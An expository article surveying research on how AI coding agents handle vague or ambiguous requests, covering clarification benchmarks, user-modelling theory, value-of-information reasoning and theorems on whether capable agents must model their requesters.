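# Ambiguous requests to coding agents and whether resolving them requires a model of the requester

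## Vague coding requests and what it means to model the person who sends them

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read, edit and run code over many steps. The requester is the person whose wishes the software must meet, such as someone who reports a bug, a client who commissions a program, or a developer working on a project. Requesters seldom write down everything they want. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test of agents in long coding sessions, reports that most real sessions open with an instruction that tends to be brief, incomplete or vague. The agent can then guess, look for evidence in the code, ask a question, or draw on what it has learned about people who send such requests. How much it needs to know about the person, as opposed to the code, is an open question.

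The answer matters because some safety researchers have proposed AI systems that do not model people. Software is a large potential market for such systems. Clients paid at least US$4,000 for each of the hundred freelance jobs behind the test in *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But the systems can serve that market only if they can handle requests as people actually write them.

### One ticket and several programs

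A user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, filed a ticket titled "Copy param ignored in TfidfVectorizer". The vectorizer turns a collection of texts into a table of word weights. The user pointed to a line where one of its methods accepts a setting named `copy` and a later line where the code uses `False` whatever the caller chose, then asked, "Is there anything I am missing?", with no further detail.

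At least four changes could resolve the ticket. If the fixed value is a mistake, the programmer should make the setting work. If the behaviour is deliberate and only the documentation is misleading, the programmer should change just the documentation. If the setting is obsolete, the programmer can delete it, which breaks every script that still supplies it, or keep accepting it and warn callers that it will be removed. The library's developers chose the warning. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the test that came with their fix, which a solution passes only if it issues a deprecation warning with the exact same wording, including version numbers. The developers had agreed on that wording in a discussion that an agent working from the ticket could not see, and OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

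The ticket is both underspecified and ambiguous. An *underspecified* request omits information that an expert would need to build the right thing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses almost this definition, which comes from the rubric that OpenAI gave its human annotators. An *ambiguous* request has two or more readings that call for different software. Many requests are both, but some are only one. "The program crashes when I save" is underspecified because it has one reading but omits nearly everything a repairer would want to know. "Sort the customers by date" looks complete, but it is ambiguous because customers have both a sign-up date and a date of last purchase.

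A question to the requester is a *clarifying question* if its answer could change what the agent builds. For example, "Should I fix `copy` or remove it?" is a clarifying question, but "Do you use this class often?" probably isn't.

It also matters whether the missing information is a fact or a wish. Facts, such as an error message, a version number or the location of the faulty file, do not depend on anyone's preferences, and an agent can often find them by running the program or searching the code. The behaviour the requester wants is a wish, and an agent cannot learn it by running the program, which shows only what the program does now. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead separate "navigational" details (which files to change) from "informational" ones (the expected behaviour or the nature of the error). Their informational class includes both facts and wishes, so an agent that gains from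 informational answers may have learned what the requester wants or may only have avoided having to reproduce a crash.

Kass and Finin (1987), in *Rules for the Implicit Acquisition of Knowledge About the User*, studied transcripts of a radio phone-in about personal finance and proposed a rule that when a cooperative person omits something relevant, they do not know of it, do not know that it is relevant, or do not know its value. One caller had $2,250 to invest and wanted to choose between a fixed and a variable rate. He also had $5,000 in a money market fund and owned three stocks, but he mentioned them only when questioned because he had not realized they were relevant.

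A bug reporter who forgets to give a version number usually knows it, as the caller did, and can supply it when asked. The person who filed the `copy` ticket didn't know whether the developers meant the setting to work, so asking would not have helped. A question's *answerability* is whether one can expect the requester to know the answer. The `copy` case also shows that the people whose wishes settle a request may not include the person who wrote it.

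### How the tests work

To score an agent on vague requests, researchers need requests whose right answer they already know. Many start from SWE-bench, a collection of resolved tickets ("issues") from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, and hidden tests check that its edit fixes the problem without breaking anything else. The *resolve rate* is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes these tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, after professional developers screened 1,699 tasks and flagged 38.3% of them for underspecified descriptions.

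*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. An agent that remembers the solution to an ambiguous task will look as though it understood the requester. For example, one task could be passed only by adding a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

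The Verified tasks are supposed to be well specified, so a researcher who wants vague ones has to spoil them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o summarise each issue, with instructions to convey the general problem while leaving out whatever a coding agent would need to solve it. They then ran agents under three conditions:

- **Full.** The agent gets the original issue and cannot ask anything.
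- **Hidden.** The agent gets the summary and cannot ask anything.
- **Interaction.** The agent gets the summary and may question a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the requester with the full issue in hand.

The simulated user also has the developers' discussion of the issue and the names of the files to change. It is told to answer from this material and otherwise to reply that it does not have the information. The gap between the Hidden and Full scores measures how much worse the agent did without the missing information, and the Interaction score shows how much of that gap it closed by asking questions.

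The summaries retain on average about 18% of the words of the full issue. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared them with issues that people had written vaguely, and found that the natural ones contain more code snippets, error messages, links and half-finished sentences. Some natural issues are just as bare, such as one that says only that a mathematics library needs ASCII printing for singularity functions. But an artificial summary tends to remove facts as well as what the requester wants, while a real person may paste in a long error message and never say what should happen instead. The researchers had a good reason not to use the natural issues, which have no verified complete version to give the simulated user.

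Other tests use the same scheme but vary when the agent may ask questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), the agent asks all its questions in one turn before it starts to code. In *LHAW* (2026), it has a tool for asking questions and must decide whether to use it. The simulated user in SWE-INTERACT gives feedback during both planning and coding. Language models also often help prepare the vague versions, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for *AM-Bench* (2026).

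Li and colleagues built their tasks from 100 software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, instead of from bug reports. They used GPT-6 Astra to extract each client's requirements from the recorded conversations between client and freelancer, and two human reviewers cross-checked the resulting tasks. The agent sees an incomplete request and some project files. It questions a simulated client who has the full requirements, while a third model, the supervisor, checks every reply before the agent receives it. The supervisor sent back replies to 561 of 4,418 questions at least once, and revision corrected nearly half of those.

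When the agent has finished asking questions, the researchers make two copies of its conversation. One copy writes the software, which then faces acceptance tests. The other answers about five questions per job on what the client wants, so that those questions cannot give hints to the copy writing the code. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, 6% of jobs passed when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Missing information was the larger part of the difficulty for this model, since only a quarter of the jobs failed when it had the complete requirements.

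### Kinds of requester model

A *requester model* is information inside the agent, stored explicitly or learned in training, that predicts what a requester means, knows or prefers. The idea long predates language models, and the survey *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024) traces research on "user models" to the late 1970s. Kass and Finin had earlier observed that in a loose sense every program contains a user model, since its designers assume something about how people will use it. Because that sense covers all software, it is more useful to ask what kind of model a program has than whether it has one.

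A *population-level* model is a model of people in general. In one of the Upwork jobs, for example, the client wanted a filter to return an empty list, not an error, when no items matched. GPT-5.6 Luna left this rule out when Li and colleagues asked it about the filter, but the program it wrote from the same conversation followed the rule. Plausibly, most people who ask for a filter want this and Luna learned that in training, though it may also have picked up the rule from the project files.

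A *role-level* model describes a kind of person. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) introduced the use of stereotypes, in which a system assigns a user to one or more types based on a small amount of information and assumes the rest. Rich's program Grundy recommended novels this way. A coding agent does something similar if it assumes that people who report issues in a widely used library want their old scripts to keep working, and therefore prefers a warning to a deletion when it handles the `copy` ticket.

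An *individual* model describes one person, such as a developer who refuses new dependencies and likes small changes. Rich (1983) argued in *Users are individuals* that models of a typical user are often not enough because users vary so much. For example, experts at a text editor want few keystrokes while beginners want full English commands, so a design that suits one group annoys the other.

Any of these models can be explicit or implicit. An explicit model is a stored profile, such as a text file recording that Dana refuses new dependencies. Dana can read, correct and delete it. An implicit model consists of regularities that the language model learned in training. For example, an agent asked to sort a list of names will almost certainly sort from A to Z, even if no stored profile specifies that order. (Rich used "implicit" to mean a model that the system infers from the user's behaviour.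 In her sense, a profile that an agent compiled by watching Dana would be implicit, even though it is stored in a file.) Someone who wants an agent without a requester model can't get one just by deleting the file, because the agent keeps the expectations about people that it learned in training.

### Three claims about what an agent needs

"Handling ambiguity requires a model of the requester" can mean at least three things, and each depends on what "requires" means. A profile of the requester is useful if it raises an agent's score, but it is necessary only if an agent without one could not reach the same score by reading the code or asking questions. Competence also needs a standard, and a fair one is that the agent produces software the requester accepts and asks no more questions than the requester is willing to answer.

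The *weak claim* is that competent handling of ambiguity needs information about what people usually mean. It would gain support if agents did well on open-ended requests only when they could draw on such information. A counterexample would be a system that, with no prior information about what people want, lists the programs compatible with a request, finds an input on which they differ, asks the requester to pick an output, and builds the program that produces it. The claim is hard to test on language models because they learned what people usually mean as they learned English, and researchers can't simply remove that knowledge to see whether the agent still copes.

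The *individual claim* is that handling a vague request competently requires a model of the particular requester. This would be trivially true if every answer to a question counted as a model of the person who gave it. An answer such as "Keep the setting and add a warning" should not count, because it is a requirement for one program, whereas a model of the person predicts things the person has not said. A good test would use two developers who send the same ticket but want different software. It would compare an agent that has the right developer's profile with one that has the other developer's profile and one that has no profile. If the agent with the right profile beats both, the gain comes from knowing the individual and not from having more text to read. If the agent without a profile does as well after asking one or two easy questions, the claim fails for requests of that kind. Tests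 like Ambig-SWE cannot make this comparison, because their simulated user is always the same character, a GitHub user with an issue to report, who has no habits that carry over from one task to the next.

The *mental-state claim* is that the agent must represent the requester's beliefs and goals as such. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) clearly distinguishes this from ordinary user modelling, but reports no experiments. Ordinary user models correlate behaviour with preferences and traits, while a "mind model" keeps explicit hypotheses about what a person believes, wants or feels, and revises them as evidence comes in. In the paper's example, an elderly man hesitates and does not mention his medicine. An assistive robot considers that he may believe he has taken it, may have forgotten it, or may be avoiding the subject, and asks him a tactful question.

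The corresponding case in software is a developer who asks for a fix to the wrong component because he is mistaken about where the fault lies. An agent that distinguishes his belief from the facts will fix the right component and tell him so. But an agent might do the same because it has learned that people who report bugs often misdiagnose them. That is role-level knowledge and requires no view of this developer's mind, so good behaviour alone doesn't show that the agent models the requester. Researchers would have better evidence if they found a representation of the requester's beliefs inside the network, and disabling it impaired the agent's handling of ambiguous requests but not its ordinary coding ability. If the agent still handled ambiguous requests well after they disabled every such representation they could find, that would be evidence against the claim that it relies on a model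 of the requester.

Neither the individual claim nor the mental-state claim implies the other. A note that Dana refuses new dependencies describes an individual without mentioning a belief or a goal, and an agent could reason about the goals of a stranger it will never meet again. An example in Rich's 1983 paper shows how hard the two are to tell apart from behavior. A customer asks the price of a ticket to New York and then the time of the next plane. The next plane leaves at 6:53 and is full, so the clerk offers a seat on the 8:04. Rich held that the clerk must have consulted a model of this customer's goal, but a clerk who knew only that people at ticket counters want seats would have given the same answer. The two clerks would answer differently if the same customer came back the next day to meet someone arriving from New York.

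## When a request alone cannot settle what to build

Suppose two people file the scikit-learn `copy` ticket in the same words, about the same version of the code. Ana has scripts that depend on the setting and wants it to work. Ben helps maintain the library and wants the setting retired, with a warning to callers. An agent that sees only the ticket and the code receives the same input both times. If it builds the same program both times, at least one of them gets the wrong program. Choosing at random doesn't help, because if the agent builds Ana's program with probability x and Ben's with probability 1 − x, it still satisfies only one of the two on average.

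The argument does not depend on how the agent works. A larger network or a longer search through the code leaves the two inputs identical. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Value of Information* about a request to book a flight to London. The request omits the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers, and even a more capable agent could not work these out from the request alone.

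Suppose 100 people send the ticket and 70 of them want the warning. An agent that treats them all alike can satisfy at most 70, and it can reliably satisfy 70 only if it has learned that most people want the warning. It might infer this from the code, if the project has retired other settings with warnings, but that is still an inference about what people want. For an agent that cannot ask, the argument therefore supports the weak claim that competence requires information about what people usually mean. To satisfy more than 70, the agent would also need information that distinguishes one sender from another.

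But most coding agents can ask. The one-line question "Do you want `copy` to work, or do you want it removed?" lets an agent satisfy both Ana and Ben without knowing anything about either in advance. When a client writes "Sort the customers by date", the agent can also provide a button for each date field, or build one version, show it to the requester and wait for a correction. The argument proves that the agent needs some information that is not in the request or the code. That information can come from a requester model or from the requester, and the choice depends on how much time and effort each takes.

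### What a guess costs and what a question costs

Suppose a request has two readings, and the more likely one has probability p. Let L be the loss from building the wrong program, c the loss from asking a question, and a the probability that the requester can answer it. An agent that guesses builds the more likely program, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. An agent that asks builds the right program if it gets an answer and otherwise guesses, so its expected loss is c + (1 − a)(1 − p)L. Asking is better when a(1 − p)L is greater than c. Decision theorists call a(1 − p)L the *value of information*, the amount by which the agent can expect the answer to improve its final decision.

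With more readings, p becomes a distribution, P(program | request, code, requester). Bayes' rule splits it into two factors: how likely this requester was, before writing anything, to want the program, and how likely they would be to write these words if they wanted it. Facts about the requester affect both factors. A maintainer is more likely than an ordinary user to want an old setting retired, and "broken" in a beginner's ticket may mean only that the program did something unexpected.

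Facts about the requester also determine a, the chance that they can answer a question. A shop owner who knows exactly how a discount should work may have no idea which database index to add. The disruption caused by asking, c, is greater if the question halts an overnight run while the requester is asleep. The harm from a wrong build, L, is much smaller for a developer who reads every change than for a client who installs it unread.

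Say that a wrong build costs 10 and a question costs 1.

| Situation | Guessing loses | Asking loses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings equally likely, every requester can answer | 5 | 1 |
| Sender's role makes one reading 95% likely, every requester can answer | 0.5 | 1 |
| Readings equally likely, 40% of requesters can answer | 5 | 4 |
| Readings equally likely, 20% of requesters can answer | 5 | 5 |

When every requester can answer, the agent does better to build the likelier program without asking only if there is more than a 90% chance that it is the one the requester wants. When the readings are equally likely, the agent does better not to ask if fewer than 20% of requesters can answer.

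With the same numbers, asking a question and modeling the requester are substitutes, in the economic sense that having one reduces the value of the other. Learning the sender's role cuts the agent's loss from 5 to 0.5 if it cannot ask, but only from 1 to 0.5 if it can, so being able to ask removes eight-ninths of the value of knowing the role. Asking cuts the loss by 4 if the agent does not know the role and by nothing if it does.

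Clarifying questions only partly substitute for a model of the requester, because an agent may need to know something about requesters to use questions well. Suppose that only 10% of requesters can answer. Asking everyone gives an average loss of 5.5, while guessing every time gives 5, so an agent that can't tell who knows the answer should always guess. An agent that recognises the 10% can ask only them and reduce its average loss to 4.6. In this example, asking helps only if the agent has a model of what requesters know.

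Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this calculation. In its question-answering version, a language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. To value a question, the assistant picks a hypothesis, has the language model answer as a user who wants that, and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. The imagined user is a model of the requester, and the model is explicit because anyone can read what the imagined user is supposed to want.

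They also tested the assistant on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. For users it had not met before, the assistant satisfied 49.5% of preferences without examples of other people's preferences and 56.0% with them. An assistant that always asked satisfied about 50%, with many times more questions. Knowing other people's preferences therefore helped with new users even though the assistant could question them. The users were language models and the tasks were not coding, so the size of the gain may not carry over to software.

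An agent has less reason to ask a question when the user can easily correct a wrong guess. In one version of their question-answering test, the user could correct wrong answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant then asked fewer questions, and its total of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for every other method they compared. Similarly, if a developer reviews each patch and the penalty for a wrong one is 1.5 instead of 10, a guess at even odds has an expected penalty of 0.75, which is less than the penalty for asking a question. An agent that is about to delete columns from a live database cannot count on its mistake being so easy to correct.

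Dong and colleagues tested a similar rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. A correct guess at an animal scored 1 and a correct diagnosis 10, so the same degree of doubt justified more questions about a patient than about an animal. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But every question within a condition carried the same fixed penalty, so the experiments did not test the effect of differences in users' patience.

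### Whether a prior over programs is enough

Someone who wants an agent without a requester model can reply that the agent needs only a prior over programs, which it can learn from code without modeling people. It can then discard the programs that don't fit the request and build the most probable of the rest.

Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a specification, provides an example. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, fills in a column from examples the user types. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, describe a system of this kind with a prior against programs that only print fixed text. Given the example that "Richard Feynman" should become "Mr Feynman", it took the "r" of "Mr" from "Richard", and so turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". The program fits the example and is fairly general, but hardly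 anyone would want it. The prior should have been based on how often people want a program rather than on the program's form.

A designer can repair this by weighting each program by how often people who send such requests want it, but the resulting prior is a population-level model of requesters. It still shows that the agent needs no separate representation of the person. The agent can average over everyone who might have sent the request and keep only P(program | request, code), which is enough to make the best possible guess about what a stranger wants. The reply therefore succeeds against the individual claim and the mental-state claim, at least for one-off requests, but not against the weak claim.

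The agent also can't decide when to ask from a prior over programs alone. The decision depends on whether Ana knows the answer and how much she minds the interruption, and both are facts about her, not about any program. The agent could use averages instead, but these would still be information about people.

### Inferring what someone means from how they put it

The wording of a request is evidence too. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people follow a *cooperative principle* by contributing what the purpose of their conversation requires. They try to say enough but not too much, say what they believe is true, keep to the point and be clear. A listener who assumes this can infer things the speaker left unsaid. If a user writes "Export fails for files with accents in their names", the programmer concludes that other files export properly, because a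 user whose exports all failed would have said so.

The *rational speech act* model expresses this idea mathematically. It starts with a literal listener, who gives equal probability to every meaning that fits the words. A speaker then prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the intended meaning. Finally, a pragmatic listener hears the words and works out which meaning would have led such a speaker to choose them.

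Pu and colleagues applied the model to programs, using examples instead of words. In their smallest illustration, the speaker has in mind an unbroken segment on a row of four cells, and reveals first that the second cell is filled, then that the third is. Four segments fit: the middle two cells, the first three, the last three, or the whole row. The literal listener gives each a probability of 0.25. The pragmatic listener gives the middle two cells 0.31 and the whole row 0.19, because a speaker who meant the whole row would more often have revealed an end cell, which rules out more alternatives. The middle two cells lead only slightly, since the first three get 0.28.

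The effect on people was much larger. Pu and colleagues had 48 participants communicate patterns on a seven-by-seven grid to two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic, by placing a few symbols. Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. They tended to mark the corners of a shape and expect the robot to infer why, but the literal robot needed extra symbols to show where the shape ended.

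The pragmatic robot had no data about human users. Its requester model was a few equations describing one rational speaker, which it applied to every participant. This is population-level information, but it includes a crude representation of a goal, since the imagined speaker has a program in mind and wants the listener to recover it. The experiment shows that such a representation is useful, but not that an agent needs one, because a system trained on enough pairs of requests and wanted programs could learn the same inferences without it. Pu and colleagues also compared the pragmatic listener with one that used a hand-made prior favouring simple patterns. The pragmatic listener needed 3.34 symbols on average, and the other needed 3.8. Even this modest gap came from a test with a simulated speaker that behaved exactly as the pragmatic listener's model assumed.

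Pragmatic inference cannot determine that Ana and Ben want different programs, because they used the same words. It favours one reading over another only if people who wanted each program would have phrased their requests differently. It also depends on the speaker knowing which program they want, and the person who filed the real `copy` ticket did not know.

*Assistance games* extend the idea from single messages to whole collaborations. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. Neither player gains by misleading the other, so both benefit if the human teaches the robot about θ.

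In one of their examples, a human wants paperclips and staples. She can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, she would make two paperclips on her own. A robot that assumes she is acting on her own learns only that she prefers paperclips. If it began with every value of θ equally likely, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that expects her to teach it concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Clients do something similar when they include an unusual test case, such as a customer who has never bought anything. The case may rarely arise, but it shows the programmer what the client cares about.

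Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the human and the robot have an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. In a coding job, θ could be the list of requirements for one program, so the robot would not need a lasting description of the client. But to form its belief, the robot must know how the human's actions depend on θ, which requires a model of the requester. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), earlier work on these games showed that in optimal play the human chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot interprets them accordingly. A robot that ignored the human's motives would misread the single staple.

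Optimal play is a high standard, though, and hard to compute. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while its own Minecraft-like building tasks had about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that, in a version where the two players interact repeatedly, efficient algorithms can get close to 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of strategies, but can't guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. So how optimal players would use a model of each other doesn't settle what a competent but suboptimal agent needs.

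### Two theorems about agents and models

Two general theorems seem to show that every capable agent must contain a model of whatever it deals with. If so, a coding agent must contain a model of the requesters it deals with.

The older theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator acts on a system to keep the outcomes steady, as a thermostat does with a room. By their definition, regulation is successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that achieves the minimum chooses its action as a function of the system's state.

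To prove this, suppose that in some state the best regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Then it could make the outcomes less spread out by shifting probability from one action to the other, so it wasn't the best. All the actions it takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest such regulator always takes the same one. This gives a mapping from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model. They concede that other regulators may be just as successful without being models, but only by being needlessly complex.

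When the theorem is applied to coding, the system's state is what the requester wants, the action is the program the agent builds, and the outcome is acceptance or rejection. If an agent returns an empty file to everyone, every requester rejects it, so the outcome never varies and the entropy is zero. Under the theorem's definition this is perfect regulation, and the "model" assigns the empty file to every wish. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *General agents contain world models*, that the mapping could be constant.

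An agent's usefulness is also weak evidence that it has a model of the requester. If it asks each requester what to build and then builds it, its programs are a function of their wishes, so it counts as a model of them even if it only follows their instructions. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) explains that the theorem shows a good regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state of the system and then acts on it, but the regulator need not work out the state internally.

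Richens and colleagues prove a much stronger result, showing how to estimate a world's transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone. They assume the world has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It receives goals of up to n steps, including either-or goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For a true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of up to 201.

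In this method, someone gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: over many attempts at some action, a certain result must occur at most k times, or it must occur more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one option. As k increases, the agent eventually switches to the other, and the value of k at which it switches reveals how probable it takes the result to be. Since the agent is nearly optimal, that estimate must be close to the truth. A second theorem limits the first by showing that an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action need not have learned any of the probabilities.

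For the theorem to show that a coding agent models its requester, the requester would have to be part of the agent's world, and several of the theorem's conditions would then fail. The agent cannot see what the requester wants, which is why the request is ambiguous. A conversation also can't return to an earlier state, because the requester remembers the last question. Most seriously, the theorem needs an agent that could steer the requester on demand, for instance by getting her to agree at most three times in the next fifty exchanges. People judge coding agents on whether the software is right, and an agent can be very good at that without being able to steer the requester. Even if every condition held, the theorem would give only the probabilities of her reactions, not a representation of her beliefs or goals.

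*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the condition that the agent must see everything and allows it to act at random. An agent with a failure rate below one half must still encode the transition probabilities of a world it may not be able to see at all. But this holds only when the goals refer to the hidden states. If they refer only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent need not know the hidden world. "Build what Ana has in mind" is a goal about a hidden state, while "get Ana to accept the patch" is a goal about an observation, and an agent trained on acceptances or test results is learning the second kind. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for taking time. Any agent penalised for each question it asks is in a similar position.

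Neither theorem, then, shows that a competent coding agent must contain a model of its requester. But the betting method does transfer to one narrow quantity, the probability of the likelier reading. In the example where a wrong build carries a penalty of 10 and every requester can answer, an agent that asks when the penalty for a question is 1 and guesses when it is 2 is acting as if that probability is between 80% and 90%. By varying the penalty for a question and watching where the agent switched, an observer could find the probability as precisely as they liked, provided that the agent chose well at every penalty. Such an agent must have learned how often people who send that request mean each thing, which is a population-level requester model. An agent that faces only one penalty needs less, since at a penalty of 1 it only has to know whether the probability is above or below 90%. An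 agent that always asks doesn't need to know even that, but it incurs the penalty for a question on every request.

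## Noticing what a ticket leaves out and recovering it from the code

An agent must notice that a ticket is missing information before it can decide whether to guess or ask. Developers who fix bugs from other people's reports have long had the same problem, and surveys show which missing details cause them trouble.

### What developers find missing in bug reports

Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2007), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, surveyed developers on Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, three large open-source projects. The 156 who replied said they most wanted the steps that reproduce the problem and the stack trace, which lists the function calls under way when the program failed. Their biggest difficulties were wrong steps and incomplete information. A survey that also covered users drew 466 responses, and in the journal version of the study, Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010)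 report that most developers find steps to reproduce, stack traces and test cases helpful, and that users find these the hardest to provide.

All of these are facts, so an agent that can run the program can often produce them itself, unless the crash happens only with the reporter's data or on the reporter's machine. The surveys cover bugs, where the desired behaviour is often obvious because nobody wants a crash. They are weaker evidence about requests for new features, which are more likely to leave out something the requester wants.

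Bettenburg and colleagues also built a prototype called Cuezilla, which gives reporters feedback on new bug reports and recommends elements to add. A tool like this can find gaps without information about the reporter, because it checks for things that repairers need. It would catch a missing stack trace but probably not the gap in the `copy` ticket, which pointed to the exact lines of code without specifying what the library should do.

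### How language models handled shortened tickets

In Ambig-SWE, the test by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, agents get the full ticket (Full), a short summary (Hidden), or the summary and a simulated user (Interaction). GPT-4o plays the user and gives short answers in at most three exchanges. The Interaction prompt states that the user has withheld helpful details and requires the agent to ask for them. The main scores therefore measure how well an agent uses answers, and a separate experiment measures whether it notices that details are missing.

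All six models resolved more tickets in Interaction than in Hidden, and fewer than in Full. The largest gain was 74% relative to the Hidden score, which would take a model from 20% of tickets to about 35%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score by asking questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The absolute scores of the two strongest models, Qwen 3 Coder and Sonnet 4, are uncertain. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give 46% and 41.8% for them in Interaction in one passage, but their breakdown by type of answer implies about 55% and 62%.

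Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 learned almost the same amount from the user by one measure, but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of tickets and Haiku 26.8%. The researchers converted the summary and the agent's knowledge after questioning into numerical vectors and measured the distance between them, which was 0.136 for Sonnet and 0.135 for Haiku. This measure gives every detail equal weight, so the details Sonnet learned may have been more useful. But the simplest explanation for the gap is that Sonnet is the better programmer.

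In the detection experiment, an agent received either the full ticket or the summary and chose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt allowed questions if anything was unclear. A second prompt encouraged the agent to check for missing details, and a third told it that its success depended on having them all. The agent was scored as correct if it asked when given a summary or did not ask when given a full ticket, so an agent that never asked would score 50%.

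| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the neutral prompt, Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the summaries and 8% of the full tickets. With the prompt that encouraged questions most strongly, it asked on 82% of the summaries and 3% of the full tickets. Sonnet 3.5 did best with moderate encouragement, because the strongest prompt also made it ask on 36% of the full tickets. Llama asked on nearly all of both once it was encouraged to. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, so the researchers had to add a compulsory phase to the main experiment in which it could only ask questions.

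Even 89% is weak evidence that a model understands what a requester has left out. The summaries had lost most of the words in the original tickets, so a script that counted words could probably tell many of the summaries from the originals. The experiment also covered only the first three turns, because models that did not ask early rarely did so later. An agent that first spent ten turns reading the code would therefore count as having missed the gap. And because the experiment recorded only whether the agent asked, we can't tell whether an agent that didn't ask missed the gap or saw it and decided to guess.

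These models date from 2024 and 2025. Researchers have since found that newer models can use answers very well but still often fail to ask for them.

### What an agent can find without asking

The location of the fault is the easiest thing to recover. One ticket concerned InheritDocstrings, a component of the astronomy library Astropy that copies documentation from one class to another. Haiku 3.5 asked the user where the component was and got the file path, but searching the code for its name would have found it. The user was simulated, and real reporters often could not have answered.

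Weaker models depended on such *navigational* answers more than most of the stronger ones. Deepseek-v2 resolved 13% of tickets when it obtained file locations and 5% when it did not, while Sonnet 4 resolved 67% and 61%. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the locations (52%) than without them (55%), and according to its logs, it searched the code again for files the user had already named. Sonnet 3.5 was an exception among the stronger models, resolving 60% with locations and 38% without, but it obtained them for only 9% of tickets. Since the agents chose when to ask, the tickets in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

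Nearly every conversation included *informational* answers, about the expected behaviour or the nature of the error. An agent can recover some of this information too. If a summary omits the error message, a capable agent can reproduce the error and read the message. Sonnet 4 did a lot of this in the Hidden condition, exploring the code at length and trying several repairs. This was so expensive that the researchers ran it on only 100 of the 500 tickets. In Interaction, both Sonnet models usually explored first, then asked only about what they had not found. Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much this way as Qwen 3 Coder (0.171 against 0.179), with an average of four questions instead of six.

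The expected behaviour is harder to recover, although an agent can look for comments, documentation and similar cases in the project. If every other function in a library raises an error on empty input, the new one probably should too. But the code shows only what the developers did before, so the agent also has to assume that the requester wants the same again.

Qwen 3 Coder sometimes supplied the expected behaviour from its own knowledge. One ticket concerned web timestamps with two-digit years, for which the existing code chose the century using a fixed cutoff of 70. In its reasoning, Qwen cited web standards and a convention from the C language, considered a moving fifty-year window, and concluded that the cutoff was arbitrary. It wrote a correct fix without exploring much of the code.

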